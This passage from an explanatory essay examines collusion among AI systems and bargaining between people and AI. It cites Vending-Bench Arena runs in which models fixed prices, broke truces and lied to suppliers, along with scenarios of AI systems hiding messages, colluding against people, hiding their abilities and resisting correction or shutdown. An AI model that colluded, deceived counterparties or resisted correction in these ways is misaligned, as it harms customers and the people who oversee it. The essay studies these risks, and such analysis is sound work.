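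The bidding example from the section on Africa, in which two patrons each value a favour at 8, shows how much that takes. If they compete, neither gains anything. If they agree to pay only the 1 that the favour costs the client, they gain 7 between them, or 3.5 each. Suppose the client has a new favour to sell every year. A patron that cheats by offering slightly more than 1 gets the whole favour and gains almost 7 this year. After that, its rival competes again and neither patron gains anything.

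Let *d* be how much next year's gain counts compared with this year's. Keeping the bargain is worth 3.5 + 3.5*d* + 3.5*d*² + …, or 3.5 / (1 − *d*). This is at least 7, the value of cheating, when *d* is at least one half. If *d* is 0.9, keeping the bargain is worth 35, five times as much as cheating. If *d* is 0.4, it is worth about 5.8, and each patron would rather cheat.

With three patrons, each gets a third of the gain, so *d* has to be at least two thirds. With ten, it has to be at least nine tenths. An agreement among many rivals is harder to keep because each has a smaller share to lose.

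The value of *d* depends on a patron's patience and on the chance of a next round. A patron that cares about next year 95 percent as much as this year, but sees only a 60 percent chance that its rival will still be there to keep the deal, has a *d* of 0.57. That is high enough for a bargain between two patrons but too low for one among three.

Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. If a patron can cheat and take the whole gain for two rounds before its rival notices, two patrons need a *d* of about 0.71. An unequal division also makes cheating more attractive, since a patron with a quarter of the gain needs a *d* of at least 0.75. Britain had the worse share of Persia, but Russian friendship elsewhere made up for it.

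Meeting the condition does not guarantee a bargain. Two patient rivals will still compete if they expect each other to cheat, and they also have to agree on the shares.

An AI system that did not age might be very patient, but it would give much less weight to next year if it expected its owners to replace it soon or a rival to overtake it.

### Why AI systems might settle with each other

Some people hope that misaligned AI systems would keep one another in check. Systems whose goals differ from people's would probably also have goals that differ from each other's, so people could set them to watch one another and reward any that reported a plot. Pessimists reply that the systems would gain more by dividing among themselves what people have.

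Part of their case is that capable AI systems would find each other easy to predict. Good reasoners facing the same problem should tend to reach the same answer, so each could predict the other by working out what it would do itself. In the most ambitious version of the argument, two systems could cooperate without communicating, because each would treat its own choice to cooperate as strong evidence that the other would do the same. People would be left out because they and the systems could not predict each other nearly as well.

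The AI systems might also find it easier to commit to an agreement. One could let another inspect its code, or they could jointly build a successor whose goals combined theirs in agreed proportions and then hand over to it everything they controlled. People could not safely join such a deal unless they could state their own goals precisely and check that the successor had them.

A simpler version of the argument needs neither of these abilities. In it, two hostile colonial powers want to exploit the same small tribe, and the tribe offers to help one of them against the other. That power takes the offer seriously, but before it meets the tribe again, it meets its rival many times to argue over borders and trade. It mentions the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in those talks, and the rival makes a better offer, perhaps a concession somewhere else. The two powers feel no loyalty to each other,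 but they negotiate with each other far more often than with the tribe.

This fits 1907 fairly well, since Persia mattered less to Britain than Germany did. AI systems could exchange thousands of messages in the time a government takes to draft one, and might hide some of what they said in ordinary-looking text.

### Why they might not

European powers often fought over territory instead of agreeing to divide it, and some peoples gained from these rivalries for a long time. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, stayed largely neutral between France and Britain for decades after 1701 and got trade goods and gifts from both. The two powers never agreed to share the Haudenosaunee, but they lost their position between them when Britain conquered French Canada in 1760 and the rivalry ended.

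Two systems that predict well could still disagree over how to divide the gains. Each would want the larger share and have reasons to exaggerate its strength. Accurate prediction could also reveal that the other side meant to cheat. To build a joint successor, both systems would have to trust the process, and a system that expected to be much stronger in a year would not want to fix its share today. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states end up in costly wars partly because of hidden information and promises they can't make binding. Better communication might reduce the problem of hidden information, but it would not make promises binding.

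People could also make it harder for AI agents to reach agreements. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on AI, argued in 2022 that developers could limit collusion by using many different systems, restricting how they communicate and giving them separate tasks. Some software engineers add that an AI service that keeps no memory between requests can't collude with anyone. That argument applies less well to current agents, which keep notes. One model in Andon Labs' simulation, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in a run.

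Another reply is that some systems may not be wholly misaligned. Those that cared somewhat about people might ally around that shared concern, as countries with little else in common allied against Germany and Japan in the Second World War. But it would be hard to tell these systems from ones that only pretended to care, since both would ask for people's help.

Whether people's help would matter depends on how much it improved an AI system's odds of winning. Suppose that two AI systems could settle and split everything, 50 each, leaving people with nothing. A fight would destroy 20, leaving 80 for the winning side. A system that allied with people and had a 60 percent chance of winning could expect 48, even before giving its allies a share, so it would rather settle. With an 80 percent chance it could expect 64, so it could promise people up to 14 on average and still do at least as well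 as by settling. People would therefore need to control something that could decide the fight, such as one side's electricity supply.

### Vending machines on the same street

Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive form of Vending-Bench, tests a much smaller version of this. All the machines are at the same location. The agents can email, trade with and send money to each other, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

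The agents have often used email to fix prices. In an early round, reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors. They agreed on $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. Later rounds went differently:

| Andon Labs' report | Models | What they did about prices |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 proposed fixed prices and all the others joined |
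| June 2026 | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5, Kimi K3 | All three made agreements and all three broke some |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | None of them colluded |

In May, Andon Labs caught Opus 4.8 raising its main drinks prices by about 34 percent after agreeing to coordinate. The model held rivals to such deals by threatening a price war, and warned one that it and its partner had deeper reserves. The condition for a lasting bargain assumes this kind of punishment.

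Fable 5 proposed cartels but finished behind both of its rivals. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it fixed prices and called this market stabilisation. Andon Labs checked the result in 24 runs of other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

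Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which fits the claim that frequent contact makes agreement easier. But Fable 5 proposed coordination in a larger share of its emails too, so contact was only part of the reason.

### One cent below the floor

The July round shows how quickly such agreements can fail. The models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece 2026).

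Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. A seller that cheated by charging $2.14 would sell all 90 and make $57.60, nearly three times as much. If the others then competed away all future profit, cheating would pay only if the seller valued each day's profit at less than about 66 percent of the previous day's.

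In a game that lasts a simulated year, future gains should matter almost as much as present ones until near the end. The models still broke their agreements, perhaps mainly because cheating did not end cooperation. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 could break that many only if its rivals kept making new ones with it.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), an article in Ukrainian, gives the fullest account of the quarrels. After the one-cent cut, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report it, because Sol's conduct was competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to the simulation's management and demanded a fine or disqualification. Management sent the same automatic reply to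 every complaint and took no action.

Opus 5 also suggested that each seller stock different products, which would have divided the market much as the 1907 convention divided Persia. Sol wanted price floors instead, but Opus 5 refused because it recognised that they would break American competition law. It later told Sol it would accept a fixed price after all, while its private reasoning shows that it planned to undercut Sol on the most profitable goods. Kimi K3 did worst. Once, when Opus 5 and Kimi made a deal, Sol stayed out and undercut them both. Opus 5 then cut its prices and waited a week before telling Kimi.

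Opus 5 also tried a different kind of leverage. It sold stock wholesale to the other two and offered them large discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted. Sol refused the offer and reported it.

Opus 5 did not win by breaking the most agreements. According to TechFeed, Sol finished the July round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. TechRepublic and Сизов both link Opus 5's behaviour towards rivals to a record balance of $11,182, but that figure comes from the test in which each model runs a machine alone, as the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* shows. The two tests give quite different results:

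| Model | Average balance alone | Balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 (July) |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 (July) |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 (September) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 (September) |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 (September) |

Every model in the table made less money against rivals, whether or not it colluded. The Arena balances from July and September can't show whether collusion is profitable, because the models differed between the two months. But Sol, which broke far fewer agreements than Opus 5 and paid customers $655 in refunds, came first in July.

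### The September round

Two months later, at least one set of models had stopped colluding. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times over four games and rejected it every time.

All three models still lied to their suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier could not check the claim, so it matched the invented price and lost money. Grok 4.7 also lied to other agents.

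The September models may have stayed out of cartels because their developers trained them to obey competition law, or because they expected to be tested on it. Either way, the restraint came from the developers, and a misaligned system beyond its developers' control might not show the same restraint.

### Pricing without messages

Economists had studied the problem in simpler markets before the Arena existed. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that basic learning programs could end up charging more than competitive prices without communicating. The programs had learned to punish a price cut with a short price war and then raise prices again.

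In a similar experiment in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent could see past prices and leave notes for itself, but could not write to the other. The agents soon charged above the competitive level. Small changes to the instructions affected how much they charged. Prices were higher when the researchers told the agents to avoid anything that undermined profitability, and lower when the researchers pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. They traced part of the effect to the agents trying to avoid starting a price war.

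Also in 2024, Ryan Lin and colleagues gave language-model agents several products to sell. They found that the agents tended to specialise until each dominated a different product, though nobody had told them to divide the market. In 2025, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues reported that sellers in a simulated auction market colluded more when they could send each other messages.

The Arena models broke their agreements even though they could write whatever they liked, while the GPT-4 agents kept prices up without communicating. This is possibly because the GPT-4 agents played the same simple game repeatedly and saw each other's prices after every round. The Arena agents also had to deal with stock, suppliers and customers, and a broken promise was only one of many things in their notes.

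The agents' orders may also have mattered. TechRepublic describes the Arena's mission as making more money than the other models. Under that order, an agreement that earns every seller an extra $1,000 helps none of them, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The agreement is useful only for tricking the others into keeping their prices high. Agents told to earn as much as possible would have much more reason to keep it. AI systems with goals of their own would probably be more like those agents, unless they cared mainly about having more power than each other.

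### Agreements that can bind

The Arena shows that some models look for ways to collude without anyone suggesting it, and that they will cheat when nobody punishes them. It provides much less evidence about systems that could make a promise binding.

In the example with two patrons, a patron that cheats gets 7 this year instead of 3.5, a gain of 3.5. If each patron first gives a neutral party a deposit of more than 3.5, which it loses if it cheats, neither gains by cheating. This holds even if there will never be another round, so the value of *d* no longer matters.

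Arena agents could send each other money, but they had no neutral party to hold a deposit, and management ignored every complaint. More capable systems might find a neutral party, or hold their pledges in software that neither side could change. They might also inspect each other's code, though each would have to verify that the other was running the code it had shown.

The history of Persia suggests that rivals can keep an agreement without any way to bind each other. Britain and Russia kept their 1907 convention for ten years, and it ended because the Russian government collapsed. Failed cartels among today's models are therefore weak evidence that more powerful AI systems would fail to agree. The models' willingness to start cartels is also weak evidence of what they would do in real life, since they knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, accepts that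 this may have affected their behavior, but doubts that models can reliably tell a simulation from real life.

### Giving rivals a reason to cheat

A client can make an agreement between its patrons harder to keep by offering one large contract instead of many small ones. A patron that breaks the agreement to win a yearly contract loses its share of the later ones, but with a single contract there are no later ones to lose. The drawback is that the client can't switch patrons afterwards. A country that rents out a data centre site one year at a time can still switch, but it gives the bidders more chances to punish one another for breaking the agreement.

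Secrecy can also help the client. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels have trouble when members can give customers secret discounts, since the others can't tell who cheated. A client that shows every offer to every patron helps the patrons enforce their agreement. It might do better to keep a discount secret until it needs to convince the other patron that the offer is real. This would be much harder if AI patrons could watch the client closely or read its messages.

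## Proposals to trade with AI systems: how long human bargaining power lasts

Playing AI patrons off against each other works only while they stay rivals. Some researchers propose that people start trading directly with AI systems while the systems still need what people supply. Their ideas range from legal rights that would let AI systems buy and sell as companies do to a one-time payment for a system that admits it is misaligned. All of these would work only as long as people have something AI systems need to buy from them.

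### Contract rights for AI systems

Under present law a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes conflict likely. A capable system whose goals differ from its owner's can expect to lose everything, so it has good reason to attack first. People who understand this have the same reason. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, illustrate the problem with invented payoffs:

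| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, when they could have had 3,000.

A contract not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it and nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal ban on deleting AI systems would work. Such protection burdens people, so the systems would expect them to withdraw it once it became inconvenient.

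One proposal is to make bargains between people and AI systems much smaller. AI systems would get the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. A system might promise a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay for breaking the promise. Contracts would depend on the other two rights, because without property rights anyone could seize what the system earned, and if people could destroy it without penalty, their offers would be closer to threats.

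In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack, so both do better by continuing to trade.

This sum treats a trade many years away as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but unless the traders are very patient, no number of trades would be enough. The formula from the section on Persia puts the value of endless trade at 3 / (1 − *d*), where *d* is now the weight of the next trade compared with this one. That exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If *d* is 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000.

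Ordinary impatience would not be a problem if the two sides traded every day. A system that valued next year 95 percent as much as this year would value endless daily trade at more than 21,000. A bigger problem is that the system might expect the trade to end. At one trade a day, the 1,667 trades needed to match the gain from attacking would take about four and a half years. A system that expected to need nothing from people after three years would gain less than 3,300 by trading and might prefer to attack.

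The example also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as though it lost everything it had earned from trade. If it could keep those earnings, a system that expected to outgrow people would do best to trade until it had done so and then attack.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights for AI systems could delay a conflict but make it worse, because the systems would have grown richer in the meantime. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law might forbid AI systems to buy weapons or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, and require them to report how they use computing power. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves. Courts could enforce the duties with fines, because a system with property has something to lose. The fines would have to reflect how far a violation helped the system towards escaping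 control, since the violation might do no other harm at first.

### Paying a system to reveal itself

A company could offer some deals without waiting for new laws. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes deals with schemers, AI systems that secretly work against their developers. The company would promise the system a donation and keep most of the money invested until people could judge whether the system had cooperated. In return, the system would demonstrate how it was dangerous, stop sabotaging safety research and give honest advice. A system strong enough to take over would probably refuse, according to *linkpost making deals with early schemers*, but a weaker one may have no better choice.

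*Agenda*, a 2026 essay on infrastructure for trading with partly misaligned AI systems, describes an AI system that thinks an attempt to take over the world would have a 20 percent chance of succeeding and a 10 percent chance of destroying the world by accident. The system offers not to try if its developers promise not to delete it, and suggests that people keep 75 percent of everything and give it 25 percent. If only expected shares matter, an attempt would be worth 20 percent to the system and 70 percent to people, so both gain from the deal because it avoids the 10 percent chance of destruction.

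The developers might show the system defences that cut its chance of success to 5 percent, and it would have to accept a much smaller offer. Better security therefore reduces what AI companies have to pay for a deal, which gives them a financial reason to invest in security.

Bargaining is difficult because a system that admits to being misaligned gives its developers a reason to retrain it at once. The *Agenda* essay suggests that each side appoint an AI delegate to negotiate in a sealed environment. The delegates would announce only the outcome, and the company would then wipe their memories. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests stating every offer in money, so that a system could bargain without revealing what it wanted.

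The system would also have to trust the company. Human organisations have a poor record of keeping promises when breaking them becomes tempting, so the *Agenda* essay proposes that companies start by keeping many small ones. Later systems would learn of these kept promises from their training text, and a long, consistent record would be hard to fake. But the company chooses the training text, and a system would have to discount this evidence if it learned that companies could remove things from it undetectably.

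Some problems would remain even if both sides kept their word. A company that pays systems to give up dangerous plans may encourage systems to invent such plans, and the essay offers no new way of telling trade from blackmail. No single company can promise a quarter of everything, because none owns that much.

### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Keeping promises is even harder when the balance of power is changing fast. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies to humans and AI a standard explanation of war between states, in which a declining power fights now because it expects worse terms later.

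Suppose people and an AI system have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would destroy 20 percent of both amounts and give the rest to the winner. People would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 percent chance next year.

If they fight now, people can expect 112, which is 70 percent of the 160 that would survive the war, and the AI can expect 48. Both would do better under a deal that gave people 60 each year, for a total of 120 to people and 80 to the AI. But next year the AI could expect 72 from a war and people only 8, so it could break the deal and offer them 8. Even if the AI gave people all of this year's 100 to make up for that, they would get 108 in total, less than the 112 they could expect from fighting now.

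Governments have acted on this reasoning. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from using it to get nuclear weapons. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 because it expected Russia to become too strong.

AI could make the problem worse because its capabilities may jump suddenly, leaving less time to adjust the terms. Some of the bargains people would most like to strike also shift power between the parties. An AI system that accepts an off-switch is weaker in every later negotiation, and so are people who let a system improve itself. Goldstein doubts that compromise would help, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power.

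He suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, measuring them better and increasing trade. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war would have borders and both sides could try to keep it within them. Limiting growth deals with the cause most directly, and for now it doesn't need the AI systems' agreement, because companies and governments still decide how fast to build them. Those companies and governments would have to agree among themselves, though, and a company that slowed down alone might lose its lead.

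### Two sources of leverage

People and AI systems could avoid war and still reach a deal that left people worse off than before AI existed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models when this would happen.

In the model, people and an AI divide all resources, which add up to 1. The share people need to be as well off as before AI can be well below 1, because AI also makes resources more productive in people's hands. With the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources four times as productive, people need a share of 0.25.

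The AI's output depends on the resources it keeps and on whether people go on working for it. If people get too little to keep working and maintain their institutions, output falls to a fraction *θ* (theta) of what the same resources would otherwise produce. *θ* measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without people to 1 if it loses nothing without them.

Suppose that the AI doesn't care about people at all, and that 0.25 is also the share that keeps them working. If the AI took everything and did without people, it would get *θ*. If it left people a share *x* and they kept working, it would get 1 − *x*, so it gains from their help only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. People are better off than before AI only if *x* is more than 0.25. Both conditions can hold only if *θ* is below 0.75.

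People's other source of leverage is the damage they can do to the AI if talks fail. If they could destroy output worth 0.1, a breakdown would leave the AI with *θ* − 0.1, so it would accept any deal that gave people less than 1.1 − *θ*. People could then get more than 0.25 as long as the AI's independence, *θ*, was below 0.85.

| AI's independence | Most it would give up for people's help | Most it would give up if people could also impose a cost of 0.1 |
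|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At 0.60, people could get the 0.25 they need just by being useful. At 0.80 they could get it only with the help of a threat, and at 0.90 they couldn't get it at all. Mohseni does not count the 0.80 case as mutual benefit, since the AI would be better off if people did not exist. The AI would also have a strong reason to remove the threat.

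In the model, growth in the AI's capability weakens people's threats but not the leverage they get from offering help. An AI that becomes twice as productive gets twice as much both with people's help and without it, so the limit stays at 0.75. But the size of a threat is the damage people can do divided by the AI's potential output. If people can destroy 10 units and that output grows from 100 to 1,000, their threat shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, and the higher limit falls from 0.85 to 0.76.

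Staying below these limits makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one. An AI with all the bargaining power would pay people just enough to keep them working or to match what they would have if talks failed, whichever was more. Suppose people would keep working for a share of 0.1 and would have even less if talks failed. By the model's measure, they would then be only about half as well off as before AI, even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

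The model also treats dependence as a single number, but an AI's dependence on people varies with how far ahead it looks. An AI with a store of spare chips might run for months without people but not for ten years. People would therefore have little leverage over it if it cared only about this year and much more if it was patient, at least until it could replace its own chips.

Mohseni's conclusion about promises is much like Goldstein's. If people expect worse terms later, they will halt the development of more independent AI while they still can, even when both sides would gain from continuing under a promise that was kept. People are most likely to get a binding promise while they still have leverage, because an AI that no longer needed them would set the terms of any later promise. But if people halted every system they found too capable, even aligned ones would have reason to hide their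 abilities. Mohseni therefore advises tracking both how capable AI systems are and how much they still need people.

### Who gets the value of people's help

In the model, competition between AI systems lets people collect the full value of their help but does not raise that value. Suppose that two AI systems, each with an independence of 0.6, bid for people's help. They would raise their offers to 0.40 and stop there, because the winner would then be no better off than the loser. If each had an independence of 0.9, the bidding would stop at 0.10, however many systems took part. If the rivals colluded, as Britain and Russia did over Persia, people would get less than the full value of their help.

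Competition among people weakens their bargaining power, as it does for rival chip suppliers. In Mohseni's model, a group that others can undercut does no better than it would without a deal, however badly the AI needs the goods, so the gains go to whoever controls a chokepoint.

The 0.40 in the example could therefore all go to a few chip companies and their governments. Mohseni calculates that if a small elite controls the AI's computing power, that elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI cares about no one. Everyone else would need the AI to care about them much earlier. Otherwise, what happened to them would depend on the elite, which would also need their work less and less.

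### Comparative advantage

AI systems might go on paying for human work even after they could do every job better. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less to do them. An AI system that was short of chips might likewise pay people to repair its servers and use its chips for something more valuable.

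The argument that comparative advantage will keep AI trading with humans fails if the AI is short of something that people also need. Suppose a robot uses 2 kilowatt-hours on a repair, while a human technician needs 40 for the same job, including food and heating. An AI with spare electricity but few chips could gain by hiring the technician. An AI short of electricity could do twenty repairs with what the technician would use, so it would do the work itself and might want the technician's electricity as well. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but think a powerful AI might solve its own energy shortage, for example by developing fusion reactors.

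Mohseni replies that comparative advantage only shows that people add something to the AI's output. If the AI's independence is 0.95, their help is worth at most 0.05 to it, and they would still need 0.25.

This reply is compatible with ordinary economics, in which people can refuse a trade that would leave them worse off because they keep what they already own. Betty still has her house and savings if Alice does her own taxes. In Mohseni's model, the AI ends up with all the resources, including people's, if there is no deal. Comparative advantage can therefore keep people fairly well off only if their property is secure without a deal.

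Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if an AI that no longer needed them left their resources alone. But the AI could ruin them without stealing anything, by outbidding them for land and energy. Owners of land and power stations would at least get paid, while people who had to buy food and electricity out of their wages would be much worse off.

### Cheap needs and limited goals

AI might also make the world so rich that people's needs cost almost nothing. If the economy grew a thousandfold, an AI could keep everyone as well off as they are today for a tiny share of its income.

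Mohseni answers that an AI which cares nothing about people has no reason to give up even a tiny share. An AI that cares a little gives up a small share more readily than a large one. In the model, the AI gives people's welfare a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose it no longer needs people, has all the bargaining power and would have to leave them 0.25. With the formula above, the weight it needs rises from 0.40 to 0.87 if its capability grows tenfold, and to 0.99 if it grows a hundredfold. If resources become more productive in people's hands at the same rate, the weight stays at 0.40.

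The exact weights depend on arbitrary units, but the contrast shows that an almost perfectly aligned AI would be necessary only if the AI's use for extra resources grew much faster than people's. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals and admits that it could be false. An AI with a modest goal might run out of uses for more land or power, and would then have little reason to take people's. Mohseni adds that people may want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably, and even an AI with modest goals would have some reason to resist correction.

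Any care that AI systems had for people would also have to last as companies and AI systems copied and modified those systems. Suppose that caring systems leave people 25 percent of their resources and uncaring ones leave nothing. Monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and take 40 percent of their resources. An uncaring system loses 20 percent on average, less than the 25 percent a caring one gives up, so uncaring systems grow faster and eventually dominate. This assumes that systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A company that retired every uncaring system it found would impose a much larger penalty.

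Mohseni cites the decline of the horse as a historical warning. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. The comparison is useful but incomplete because humans, unlike horses, can own property and vote.

### Law that outlasts leverage

Legal rights could protect people after their work had lost its value, much as savings support retired people. Mohseni argues that AI systems would respect contracts and property only while doing so benefited them more than breaking the law. After people had lost their leverage, the law would hold only if something enforced it, either another AI that cared about people or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

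The reply assumes that AI systems would have no reason of their own to protect people's property. But a large society of AI systems might want secure property for its own trade, and might punish a member that stole from people, because tolerating one theft would make everyone's property less safe.

In the model, if the AI did not need people at all, this punishment would have to impose a loss larger than the share of output people needed. At a share of 0.25, an AI that stole from people would have to lose more than a quarter of everything it could produce. If growth had cut the share to 0.01, a loss slightly above 1 percent would be enough. Law and small human needs are therefore a stronger defence together than either is alone. A punishment such as exclusion from trade would also grow with the AI's output, unlike a fixed amount of damage that people could do.

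This depends on the other AI systems seeing theft from people as a threat to themselves. They might instead treat people as a special case and agree among themselves to take people's property.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Nobody has measured how independent AI systems are in Mohseni's sense, but Anthropic has published a rough indicator for one kind of work. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company estimated in September that Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

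The direction of change is believable. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI systems reproduced about 20 percent of the published results in the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later.

The 26 percent figure is weaker evidence. Anthropic produced it from its own models' ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. It covers research at one company, and research is among the easiest work for a language model to take over because so much of it is code and text. It leaves out the people who make the chips, run the power stations and replace failed servers.

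If the share kept rising along an S-shaped curve at the same rate, it would pass 90 percent by February 2027. Two estimates are far too few to support this forecast, and the rise could slow if the easiest tasks went first.

Even a reliable figure for the share of work AI does would not measure how well it could manage without people. If people refused to work tomorrow, Anthropic's research would probably stop soon rather than continue at 26 percent of its usual pace, because Claude could not keep the data centres running. Research could also stop if AI did 95 percent of the work and the last 5 percent were essential. In that case, people would keep most of their leverage until AI systems learned to do the last few jobs, and could then lose nearly all of it within months.
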